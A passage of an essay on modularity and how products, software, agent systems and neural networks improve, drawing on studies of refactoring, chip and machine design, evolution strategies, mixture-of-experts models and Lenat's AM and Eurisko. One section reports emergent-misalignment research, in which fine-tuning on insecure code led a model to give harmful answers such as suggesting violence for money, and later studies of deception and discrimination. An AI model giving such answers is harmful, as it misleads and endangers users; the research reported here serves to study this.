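Some of the evidence supports this. The gap between healthy and unhealthy code was smallest for the most capable systems. Sturtevant thought that developers in the core struggled partly because they would have to trace chains of indirect dependencies through the whole system, which may be more than a human mind can do. Software can list those chains automatically, as it did for his study. In the step-based design of Parnas's index program, changing how the lines were stored affected all five modules,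 but an agent might rewrite them much faster than a person could.

Agents' attention is still limited, though. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tested them on large refactorings that require coordinated edits to many files. They often found and changed the central files correctly, but failed to make the matching edits in the code that used them, the configuration files, the documentation and the tests. In failed attempts, the agents often repeated a cycle of reading files, trying edits, failing tests and undoing the edits. Better models could plausibly fix this, because everything that needed editing was in the program for them to find. A more modular program would also have fixed it, because it would have needed fewer edits.

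Other difficulties would remain even for an agent with perfect knowledge of the code. The groups designing Intel's Itanium chip couldn't have avoided their conflicts over space and timing by reading one another's plans more carefully. Microsoft's gateway bug appeared only under heavy load on machines with many cores, so finding it required testing under those conditions as well as examining the right code. An agent that reads every line of a library still can't see what thousands of outside users rely on.

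Cheap labour also helps less when a product's parts have more links between them. In the cost model of McNerney and colleagues, suppose agents make a thousand times as many attempts to improve a product as people had made before. If single parts are as easy to improve as in the earlier examples, the cost of the modular twelve-part product eventually falls to about 18% of its previous level, but that of the fully linked one only to 56%. These attempts are blind, so an agent that understands the product would do better with both designs. But the model already assumes that every attempt is tested perfectly, so more thorough reading and testing wouldn't remove the difference.

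Links matter even more if many agents work at once. Suppose each agent is changing a different file, and each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of interfering with the work of any one other agent. With ten agents, there are 90 ways for one to interfere with another, and the chance of no interference is 91%. With 100 agents, there are 9,900 ways, and the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. The agents could avoid this by merging and testing their changes one at a time, but then they would have to wait for one another.

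None of these studies cleanly separates the limits of attention from the limits that interactions impose. In Sturtevant's company, complicated code inside a file had no significant effect on a developer's overall output, but working in the core significantly reduced it. This suggests that the links between files slowed developers down, but they may have done so either by causing harm or by being tiring to trace. Researchers could now test this by building two versions of the same large program, one modular and one tangled, and giving the same agents the same changes to make in both. If the gap in performance between the versions closed as the agents became more capable, attention would have been the main limit.

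## What modularity costs and where it misleads

Engineers often link parts deliberately, because a part that does several jobs can save weight, space or money. Separating those jobs makes the parts easier to change, but it can also make the product worse. The cost model of McNerney and colleagues leaves out this drawback. In their model, links between parts only slow improvement, so removing a link never makes the product worse.

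### Parts that do several jobs

The outer case of a car's automatic transmission holds in the fluid, reduces noise, carries the load from the engine and keeps the gears, shafts and clutches in position. If each job had its own part, engineers could change the soundproofing without disturbing the gears, but the transmission would be bigger and heavier. Whitney (2002) used this example in *Physical Limits to Modularity* to explain why machines can't be as modular as computer chips.

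His sponsors at DARPA, a US military research agency, had urged his group to copy the methods of chip designers. These methods were appealing because about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into production in three years, while a car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years. Chip designers test each basic circuit thoroughly once, store the design in a library and combine copies of it. This works because a circuit behaves almost the same no matter how many others it is connected to.

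Machines that transmit a lot of power can't isolate their parts this way. In a simple electrical circuit, a source delivers the most power to a load whose resistance equals its own, but connecting that load halves the source's voltage. A load with a million times the resistance barely changes the voltage, but it receives only about four millionths as much power as the matched load. That is enough for a chip, which needs only the signal, but a propeller needs the power. Whitney wrote that a turbine isolated from its propeller as thoroughly as one circuit is from the next would be the size of a house, with a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

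Side effects are also harder to stop in machines. A chip that uses 5 volts for a 1 reads anything below half a volt as 0, so small disturbances disappear instead of accumulating. But engineers have to balance a jet engine's rotor to within about 0.01%, or it will explode. Standard interfaces have bigger drawbacks in machines too. The pins that connect a disk drive to a computer are much bigger than the signal requires, so manufacturers can standardise them without losing performance. A standard connection between an engine and a gearbox would add size and weight that the design may not allow.

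Whitney argued from physics and examples and didn't measure how much modularity reduces performance. The patent study by Basnet and Magee partly fits his argument. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts of words that suggest interference between parts, but electrical telecommunication, which carries signals, came fourth. Intel's Itanium teams also had trouble separating the modules of a chip once space and timing were tight. Whitney accepted that chips with closely packed components need more checking as a whole, so tight limits may matter as much as high power.

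A modular design that starts out worse than an integrated one can overtake it by improving faster. If the integrated design is 20% better at first but improves by 5% a year, a modular one that improves by 10% a year catches up in about four years. Faster improvement does not help if the first version has to meet a strict limit, such as an aircraft's maximum takeoff weight. Software can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Parnas, for instance, suggested a tool that would remove module boundaries from the running program.

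### Boundaries in the wrong places

Modularity works best when designers know which parts belong together. There are about 4.2 million ways to divide twelve parts into groups, and some links between parts show up only when the parts operate together. Ethiraj and Levinthal used simulations to study what happens when designers group the parts wrongly.

Each simulated product consisted of 30 yes-or-no decisions that interacted like the parts in the NK model. The decisions formed five modules of six, with a few links between modules. The designers didn't know this and divided the decisions into 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 or 30 equal modules. In each period, every module's team considered reversing one of its decisions and did so if this improved its own module.

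With the correct five modules, average performance rose from about 0.5 to 0.680 over 100 periods. With a single module, the designers could try only one change per period, so performance reached 0.663 after 100 periods, but it rose to 0.685 after 1,000. With 30 modules, performance stopped improving after about ten periods and then fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575.

When a system is split into too many modules, teams can keep undoing one another's work. Suppose part A works best when its setting matches part B's, but B works best when the two differ. If each part has its own team, A's team will change its setting to match, B's team will change its setting to differ, and so on forever. A single team responsible for both parts would compare the combined results and stop.

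Designs with three or six modules did not perform significantly differently from those with the correct five, even though every boundary in the six-module design cut through a true module. Ethiraj and Levinthal also tried modules of unequal size, but set that version aside because it did not separate the effect of choosing the wrong number of modules from that of putting decisions in the wrong ones. Their main results are therefore weaker evidence about misplaced boundaries than about having too many or too few modules.

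They concluded that designers who are unsure should make their modules too large rather than too small. This still held when ten firms could copy whole modules from one another. There, each extra module lowered performance by 0.0075 on average, and each missing one by 0.0059. The difference per module is small, but designers could have 25 modules too many and only four too few. The advice also depends on teams judging changes only by their own modules. If each change also had to improve the whole product, teams could not keep undoing one another's improvements, but they would have to test the whole product much more often.

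People who divide a task among several AI agents face a similar choice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that single agents matched or outperformed several kinds of team on multi-step reasoning questions when both could do the same amount of reasoning. It recommends dividing work where there are real differences, such as separate permissions or sensors, and warns that copies of one model with different job titles don't provide independent evidence. Coordination can also add work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), one type of team needed an average of 44.3 turns of reasoning, 6.2 times as many as a single agent.

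### When a good division goes out of date

Boundaries that were right at first can become wrong as technology changes. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied changes that keep a product's main components but link them in a new way. A company that makes large ceiling fans already understands blades and motors, but to make portable fans it has to learn how motor size, blade size and housing weight affect one another in a much smaller machine.

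Companies often lack this knowledge because their organisation mirrors the old design. Once an industry settles on one design, companies stop investing in knowledge of other arrangements. They set up a blade team and a motor team, which learn what to tell each other and what they can ignore. These habits save time only while the links between blade and motor stay the same.

Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. They collected data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed over a hundred people. The basic technology hardly changed, but the industry went through four architectural innovations, and each time a new firm took the lead.

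In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which can cause damage by pressing the mask against the wafer. That year it introduced the first contact aligner that could also leave a small gap between them. Kasper only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap. This mechanism had mattered little in the old machines because it separated the mask and wafer only during alignment. Now it had to hold them exactly parallel during exposure, and its ability to do so depended on how it fitted with the rest of the machine. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, the usual cause of trouble with its older machines. When Canon introduced a machine with a redesigned mechanism, Kasper's engineers dismissed it as a copy of their own. Canon went on to take 67% of sales of this type of aligner, and Kasper took 8%.

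The same thing happened to later leaders. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how the individual components of two competing designs would improve, but didn't foresee how those improvements would work together in the rival design. GCA, which overtook Perkin-Elmer, had organised its engineers by component, which left few of them responsible for the interactions between components that its competitor Nikon had improved. GCA's share of sales fell from 55% in one generation of machines to 12% in the next.

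This is Minsky's Investment Principle applied to a whole design. Each firm kept learning about its components while neglecting other ways to arrange them. Modularity can make this worse, because people have little reason to question the boundaries between modules while the modules keep improving.

These cases don't show how often firms fail this way. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples, and acknowledged that other problems contributed to the failures. Kasper, for instance, changed its top managers several times and had trouble running a large factory. The industry as a whole also kept improving. The smallest pattern its machines could print shrank from 15–20 microns to less than half a micron in some cases.

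### Better modules, worse system

Delay, security and safety depend on the whole system, so a team can't judge them by testing only its own module. Suppose a driverless car has one module that detects objects, another that predicts their movements and a third that chooses a response. Each takes 30 milliseconds and is right 95% of the time, and the car must respond within 100 milliseconds. Then each team raises its module's accuracy to 97% by letting it take 40 milliseconds. If the modules' errors are independent, the chance that all three are right rises from 86% to 91%. But the response now takes 120 milliseconds instead of 90, so it always comes too late.

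Designers could prevent this by stating a time limit in each interface. Errors that happen to cancel out are harder to guard against. Suppose a navigation program adds the time estimates from two modules, each covering one part of a journey. One module overestimates by 10 minutes and the other underestimates by 9, so the total is 1 minute too long. If the teams reduce these errors to 6 and 2 minutes, the total is 4 minutes too long.

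In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found a case in which a better module made a system worse. In the system they studied, one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with a more accurate one, which lowered the average error on that model's own test from 1.28 to 1.21. Even after they retrained the car detector on the new estimates, its score fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The new distance model was better at close range but worse at long range, where most of the cars were.

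The drop was small, and perfect distance estimates would have raised the score to 68.1, so better estimates can help a great deal if they improve in the right places. One pedestrian detector's score fell further, from 34.4 to 27.6. But when Wu and colleagues trained that detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model improved its results. They argued that trained models rarely behave like well-designed software modules because nobody has specified exactly what each model should do.

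Improvements can also interfere with each other. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to improve the software around a coding agent, including its tools and long-term memory. After ten rounds, the agent solved 77.0% of the test tasks, up from 69.7%. Several of the new parts helped on their own, but the gain from combining them was not the sum of their separate gains. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent did better with only the new memory than with all the new parts. The model was good at predicting which tasks its changes would help the agent solve, but not which tasks they would cause it to fail.

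### What the remedies cost

Designers can redraw outdated boundaries in a periodic redesign, as Mozilla's developers did. But people working on a redesign aren't improving the existing modules, and changing the interfaces may break anything that relies on them. Suppose a redesign halts a product's progress for two years and then raises its rate of improvement from 5% to 10% a year. The product needs about two more years to catch up with where it would have been without the redesign. Designers also have to choose the new boundaries before they can see all the new links.

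Keeping alternatives available can reduce the risk of choosing badly. For software, this may require little more than saving old versions. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) measured language models' performance in five subject areas as AI agents trained them over several rounds. In 24 of 45 cases, final performance was lower than in the best earlier round. A saved copy would preserve the earlier gain, but the best version for one subject might not be the best for another.

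Developing an alternative hardware design can be extremely expensive. Itanium cost an estimated $5 billion, and Ethiraj and Levinthal note that Intel and its partner Hewlett-Packard bet on only one design. If we treat designs as financial options, as Baldwin and Clark suggested, and their values follow the same normal curve as before, a second independent design adds about 71% as much expected value as the first. But it costs just as much to develop, so a company may reasonably decide against it.

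Whole-system tests can catch harm that tests of single modules miss, but they take time. Lin and colleagues' ten rounds took about 32 hours, partly because each round tested the agent at least twice on all 89 tasks. Testing every combination of parts takes even longer, since each additional part doubles the number of combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, such as planning instructions and memory, in agents based on a small language model. On two sets of questions, some smaller combination did better than all five. With the strongest model, the difference almost disappeared. Even for the small model, the sum of the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation on one set of questions, so a much smaller number of tests could have found most of the problem.

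A whole-system test may also not show which module caused a bad result. The system in *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) passes work through eight agents in turn, and its designers could not trace the final result to any one of them. Their records provided separate evidence about only three. *Optimas* (2025) proposes learning a measure for each component of how much its output contributes to the overall result. Engineers can then improve components separately with fewer runs of the whole system. But these measures are estimates and could become misleading when other components change.

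Engineers could instead train all the models in a system together, using errors in the final result to adjust every model. Wu and colleagues point out that this is often impractical when different companies own the models or when thousands of others depend on one of them. Even when joint training is possible, a change that helps one task may harm another.

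## Neural networks, which improve without designed modules

Engineers routinely train all the parts of a single neural network together. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its *weights*, and large language models have billions of them. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. A change to an early weight can affect everything that later layers compute, and no stated interface limits how one layer can depend on another. Such networks have still improved steadily for more than a decade, though they should have stalled early if interactions made improvement as hard as Minsky feared.

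### Following every slope at once

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model has a high loss when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times.

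Measuring the slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take billions of runs for a single step. A method called backpropagation finds them all by working backwards from the error through the layers, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Gradient descent then uses the slopes to change the weights in a direction that reduces the error, whereas mutations in Fisher's model go in random directions.

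The weights still interact. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, both 1, and should turn an input of 1 into 2. Raising either weight to 2 would solve the problem, but raising both would give 4, which is further from 2 than the original output of 1. Gradient descent avoids this by moving both weights a little at a time. If each goes to 1.2, the output is 1.44. The slope for each weight depends on the other weight's value, so the method recalculates both slopes before moving again, and the weights settle at about 1.41.

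This works because a network's behaviour usually changes smoothly with its weights, even though the network has an enormous number of interactions. In the fully interacting NK model, by contrast, neighbouring versions have unrelated performance, so there is no slope to follow.

The gradient also covers links that nobody knows about. An engineer planning a change has to think of the paths along which harm could spread. The gradient includes all of these paths, but it captures only harm that shows up in the loss on the training examples.

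### Why pipelines gave way

Engineers used to divide speech recognition and translation into modules by hand. In a typical speech recogniser, one module estimated which sounds a recording contained, a pronunciation dictionary linked sounds to words, and a third module scored how plausible each sequence of words was. Translation programs had separate components for matching phrases, reordering them and making the result fluent. A team could improve one component without rebuilding the others.

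These boundaries could also discard useful information. If a speech recogniser passes only its best guess, "ice cream", to a translation program, the alternative "I scream" is lost. During the 2010s, researchers increasingly replaced such pipelines with single networks trained *end to end*, from the raw input to the final output. Google began moving its translation service to a neural network in 2016. End-to-end training adjusts every weight to reduce the final error, so early layers learn to provide what later layers can use. This avoids the problem Wu and colleagues found, where a distance model improved on its own test but made the car detector worse.

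Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations help explain why giving up the modules slowed improvement so little. Their undivided design improved slowly because its designers could try only one change per period. Gradient descent changes all the weights in every step, so an undivided network avoids this limit. Engineers did lose some convenience, however. They could add a word to an old speech recogniser by adding a line to its dictionary, but a network trained end to end has no such dictionary.

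### Random changes to a trained model

Gradient descent chooses its changes carefully, so its success doesn't show how a trained network would respond to a random one. To find out, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and added random noise to every weight at once. The noise followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. They defined the *solution density* as the chance that such a change raises a model's score by at least a margin *m*:

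*δ*(*m*) = P[*s*(*θ* + *ε*) ≥ *s*(*θ*) + *m*].

Here *θ* is the list of weights, *ε* is the noise and *s* is the score on some task.

Each model was tested with 500 random changes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of changes that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. These figures include ties, but the share of changes that improved performance by at least 5% also rose with model size.

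This looks like the Optimization Paradox in reverse, since the larger models were better to begin with. But changes that helped with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 random changes by their results on each of seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, and the rankings agreed less for larger models. The original model was apparently a compromise between many tasks, so it could be near its best overall while still having plenty of room to improve on any single one.

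A much smaller experiment supports this explanation. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves, then looked for random changes that made them better at continuing a straight line. Some changes helped networks that had learned many kinds of curve. Networks that had learned only straight lines were already almost perfect, and random changes couldn't improve them. Small random changes had almost no effect on untrained networks.

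Gan and Isola also turned random changes into a training method. They made thousands of variants of a model, scored each on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation, although models trained with gradient-based methods had only one attempt at each answer. Part of the gain came from formatting. On GSM8K, the method raised the score of one model with 3 billion weights to 86.7%. About 19 percentage points of this came from problems the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and about 12 from problems it had got wrong.

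The voting method may not need changes to the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some words over others. In OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model, these preferences raised the score on a set of competition maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the same number of random weight changes raised it to 74.7%. On most other reasoning tasks, the two methods performed about equally well. The gains therefore seem to come from producing varied answers, selecting the better variants and voting. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and they don't dispute that many random weight changes raise a model's score.

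### Better parents from worse offspring

Comparing small and large models doesn't show how a single model changes as it improves. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues tracked this during training in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026). They used *evolution strategies*, a method that makes many randomly altered copies of a model and uses their scores to update it. In their main experiments, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on Countdown and 4 × 4 Sudoku.

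Training ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the researchers made 30 "offspring" by adding noise to every weight of the current "parent". The noise was the same size as in Gan and Isola's experiment. They scored every offspring on the same 800 problems and then changed the parent's weights by

Δ*θ* = (*α*/*N*) × (*Z*₁*ε*₁ + *Z*₂*ε*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ*ε*ₙ), where *Z*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean score)/(standard deviation of scores).

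Here *N* = 30, *ε*ᵢ is the noise for offspring *i*, *R*ᵢ is its score, and *α*, which sets the step size, was 0.0005.

At the start of training, a substantial share of the offspring beat the parent. Partway through, this share fell to zero, but the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with an OLMo 2 model and with a network of 60,000 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights.

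The update can work because it compares the offspring only with one another and doesn't use the parent's score. Suppose the parent solves 70% of the problems and its two offspring solve 60% and 64%. Their mean score is 62% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so *Z* is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. The update moves the parent away from the first and towards the second.

Averaging then removes much of the randomness. Each random change has a small component *u*ᵢ along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and a much larger component sideways. If the score changes steadily along the gradient, *Z*ᵢ is about equal to *u*ᵢ, so offspring *i* contributes *u*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ in that direction. This is positive even if the offspring went downhill, because its weight is then negative. These squares average 1, so the update moves the parent a distance *α* uphill on average,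 whatever the number of offspring. The sideways components point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. The sum of *N* of them is typically only √*N* times as long as one, so their average is 1/√*N* as long. With 30 offspring, averaging divides the sideways movement by about 5.5.

With *d* = 7 billion weights, the remaining sideways movement is *α*√(*d*/*N*), or still about 15,000 times the movement uphill. But the whole update is only about one eleventh as long as the change that produced each offspring. In the model that Dailey and colleagues use, the harm from moving sideways grows with the square of the distance, so the update causes only about 1/120 as much of this harm as a typical offspring's change, which is how the average of 30 harmful changes can be helpful.

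Smaller changes would produce some offspring that beat the parent, but when Dailey and colleagues tried noise a quarter and a tenth as large, training made much less progress. The score varies irregularly over very short distances, which hides the overall slope when the changes are small. The researchers also tried moving the parent towards only the best of the 30 offspring, by the length of a normal update. This improved the parent, but less than the weighted average did.

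The Optimization Paradox predicts this falling share of better offspring. But Minsky's conclusion, that improvement becomes harder to find, depends partly on how a system uses failed changes. A search that kept only offspring better than their parent would have stopped once there were none. Evolution strategies continued because they could use differences in how badly the offspring failed to estimate the slope. This requires a test precise enough to rank the failures. The effect was strongest when the researchers used all 800 problems in every round, and their figures describe performance on the training problems themselves.

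### Side effects that the loss misses

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a narrower task. The loss usually covers only that task, so training can damage other abilities without raising the loss. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common gradient-based training method. The two did about equally well on the Countdown task, but models trained with evolution strategies got steadily worse at an earlier skill, and their weights moved about 1,000 times as far as those of models trained with GRPO.

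It isn't clear that the distance caused the forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a smaller difference, with weights moving 41 to 44 times as far as under GRPO, and suggests that much of the movement barely affects the score. This fits the 15,000 steps sideways for each step uphill. But movement that doesn't affect Countdown may still affect something else. The forgetting study tracked only one earlier skill, so it can't show how widespread the damage was. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing examples of older tasks into training, but they can't include everything a large model can do.

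Even an edit to a single fact can have side effects. Some methods find the weights most responsible for a fact and alter only those. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may also place other Paris landmarks there, because the facts share weights. It may still recommend the Eiffel Tower to someone planning a trip to France, because other weights encode related facts that the edit didn't reach.

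In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure computer code, with a surprising side effect: the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a quick way to get money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it with bad medical advice and other narrow training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the effect on eight models and 13 sets of training data. They used 3,202 test items about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 sets, they trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the effect, rather than fine-tuning in general.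 Two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways, which a single score would not show.

One explanation is that writing insecure code and giving harmful advice both draw on a "persona" inside the model, which fine-tuning strengthens. The persona would then resemble the shared data store in Stevens and colleagues' programs, which linked otherwise unrelated pieces. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions implied by the training examples, or to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation rests on different models and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly, which suggests that at least some of the links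 already existed.

The effect is also less regular than early reports implied. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little further training could quickly reverse the misalignment. When Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length, most of this rapid recovery disappeared.

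### Building modules into networks

Engineers have put some modularity back into networks, mostly to save computation. In a *mixture of experts*, some layers each contain many small networks, called experts, and a *router* that selects a few of them for each word or part of a word. The model can therefore have many weights but use only a small share of them at a time.

Despite their name, experts rarely divide the work neatly by subject, with one for chemistry and another for law. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that routers send inputs to the same experts when the network represents those inputs similarly, whether or not people would group them together. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that a single expert often covers several unrelated concepts. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in the later layers mostly do very narrow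 jobs, such as closing brackets in mathematical notation.

As a result, engineers can't simply keep the experts for one subject and discard the rest. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tried this with a standard model that had 128 experts in each such layer. Its scores on subject tests fell by about 10 percentage points when they kept a quarter of the experts and by 15 when they kept an eighth. They trained a second model, EMO, in which all the words of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Since a document usually stays on one subject, groups of experts specialised in subjects such as maths or programming. EMO's scores fell by only about 1 point with a quarter of the experts and about 3 with an eighth.

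The researchers didn't assign subjects to experts by hand because they thought fixed, human-defined subjects would limit what the model could learn. The same argument supports end-to-end training over pipelines. Modularity slightly lowered most of the model's scores. With all its experts, EMO scored between 0.8 and 1.9 points below the standard model on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 above it on the fifth. The experiment showed that groups of experts can work alone, but not that engineers could retrain one group without harming the others' skills.

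*Adapters* separate a change from the original model. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each table of weights a correction calculated from two much thinner tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical correction takes 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the adapter is harmful, engineers can remove it and get the original model back exactly.

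But an adapter's effects aren't confined to one task. Even the smallest LoRA adapters can cause emergent misalignment. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) may partly explain why. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, LoRA mostly pushed the network's internal state in the same direction for every input. The researchers then trained a much simpler adapter that adds one fixed list of numbers per layer, whatever the input. It averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models. A push that applies to every input could easily affect questions unrelated to the training task.

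These results also suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. LoRA relied more on changes specific to each input when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher. Gröger and colleagues found that the constant part of the change alone kept 74% of the gain on these rules, compared with 92% on tasks like copying the input or returning its last word.

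*Model merging* averages the weights of several models that started from the same original, to try to combine their improvements. This can work even though the models have no interfaces, because their weights still correspond to one another. When Dufour and colleagues averaged 50 selected random variants of OLMo 3, its Countdown score rose only from 66.6% to 68.4%, while letting such variants vote raised it to about 91%. This was a hard test for merging because the variants differed only by random noise, most of which cancels in the average, whereas models that training has moved in useful directions have more to combine.

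### Modules that form during training

Training might also produce modules that nobody designed. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for them in six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical events and reasoning about other people. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons (the network's small computing units) that contributed most to the right answers. Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different areas.

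The researchers then interfered with the neurons for one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same area and by only 2.5 when they didn't. The separation was sharpest for language, where interfering with the neurons barely affected reasoning. In Simon's terms, this looks like near-decomposability, although a test of the most important neurons could miss many weak links among the rest.

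Researchers can also miss modules by looking at individual neurons. Suppose one neuron carries *x* + *y* and another carries *x* − *y*, where *x* matters for one task and *y* for another. Disabling either neuron harms both tasks. But the sum of the two neurons depends only on *x* and their difference only on *y*, so removing the difference harms only the second task. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this kind of structure in small networks that seemed to have no modules. They scored how selectively they could disable one of two tasks. For one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they removed groups of neurons and 0.47 when they removed combinations like the difference above. A dependency matrix of the same network could therefore look tangled or modular, depending on whether its author treats neurons or combinations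 of neurons as the parts.

The main evidence on the other side comes from networks that each draw a single picture. People had evolved some of these on a website called Picbreeder by repeatedly choosing images they liked. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The trained networks matched the outputs but lacked the nearly modular internal structure of the evolved ones. They represented what should have been one concept in several disconnected pieces, and changes to one feature disturbed others.

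Kumar and colleagues worry that large models have the same fault. If a model stores arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, learning a better method for one won't help with the other. Minsky had made the same complaint about AI programs that couldn't benefit from one another's improvements. But the picture networks were tiny, and each learned a single fixed target. Fixed targets also tended to produce tangled circuits in Kashtan and Alon's simulations. A language model has to learn a huge variety of tasks that share subproblems, which might favour modules. Han and colleagues point out that training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons, so the energy savings that may favour modules in brains can't explain the modules they found.

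Both findings could be true of the same model. Its neurons for language could be largely separate from those for physical reasoning, while its arithmetic is scattered over several places. Minsky's remedy requires more modular networks to be easier to improve, but none of these studies tested whether they were.

### Minsky's objection to numbers

Minsky expected little of large neural networks until people gave them "higher reflective levels". Without these, he wrote in *Part VI. Common Sense*, the networks wouldn't be able to represent the concepts needed to understand their own numbers. Language models still store their knowledge as numbers, yet those that Han and colleagues tested averaged at least 81% in each of the four areas. No one had to add the labelled links between concepts that Minsky preferred. Someone could defend him by arguing that a model that writes out its reasoning and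 checks it has acquired a reflective level, though the same numerical weights produce that reasoning.

He was right that people can tell little about what a single number means by looking at it. Researchers have to disable neurons or search for combinations of them to find out what a network has learned. But he was wrong to expect that a network couldn't make good use of knowledge in this form. The opacity mainly hinders people who want to change the network. They can't look up what else depends on a weight, so they discover side effects like emergent misalignment only if they happen to test for them.

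## Programs that modify themselves

Ordinary code is easier to change deliberately than a neural network's weights, because a reader can usually see what each piece is for. Since the 1970s, researchers have used this advantage to write programs that improve other programs and sometimes themselves. Minsky and Hall both listed Douglas Lenat's AM among the systems that stalled, and Hall also listed its successor, Eurisko.

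### AM, Eurisko and the language of their rules

AM began in 1976 with elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and searched for interesting new ones. It relied on *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next or judging how promising a result was. One heuristic was to give a two-input operation the same input twice. With addition this produces doubling, and with multiplication it produces squaring.

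AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and created new ones by making small changes to them. For example, a program can test whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items and then comparing the rest of the lists in the same way. If AM deletes the comparison of first items, the program checks only whether the lists run out at the same time, that is, whether they have the same length. This is a large step towards the idea of number.

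Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, argued that AM owed much of its success to Lisp. Lisp's designer based it on mathematical ideas, so a simple mathematical concept usually makes a short Lisp program, and a small change to that program often produces another meaningful concept. AM didn't need much foresight because useful concepts were close together in Lisp. Wagner and Altenberg made the same point about Gray code, in which a search can reach the next number by changing a single digit.

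AM's progress slowed as it moved from sets into fields such as number theory. Lenat and Brown thought its main limitation was that it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for these fields. The obvious remedy, letting AM modify heuristics the way it modified concepts, almost always produced useless rules, and often harmful ones. Each heuristic was a long piece of Lisp code, and Lisp isn't specially suited to expressing advice about research, so deleting a line was much more likely to break a rule than to turn it into a different good one.

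For Eurisko, Lenat developed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled *slots*. Some slots held the conditions for applying the rule, some held the actions it recommended, and others held facts about the rule, such as how useful it had been. The rule about repeated inputs, for example, might have a slot for "operations with two inputs". Changing this to "operations with three inputs" gives a different rule that still makes sense. The edits were as simple as before, but most of them now produced something meaningful. A slot works somewhat like a module with an interface, because the rest of the rule depends on the slot holding a condition, but not on which one.

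Eurisko worked in eight areas, including circuit design, and won two national tournaments of a game about designing fleets of spaceships. Lenat guided it throughout and gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning.

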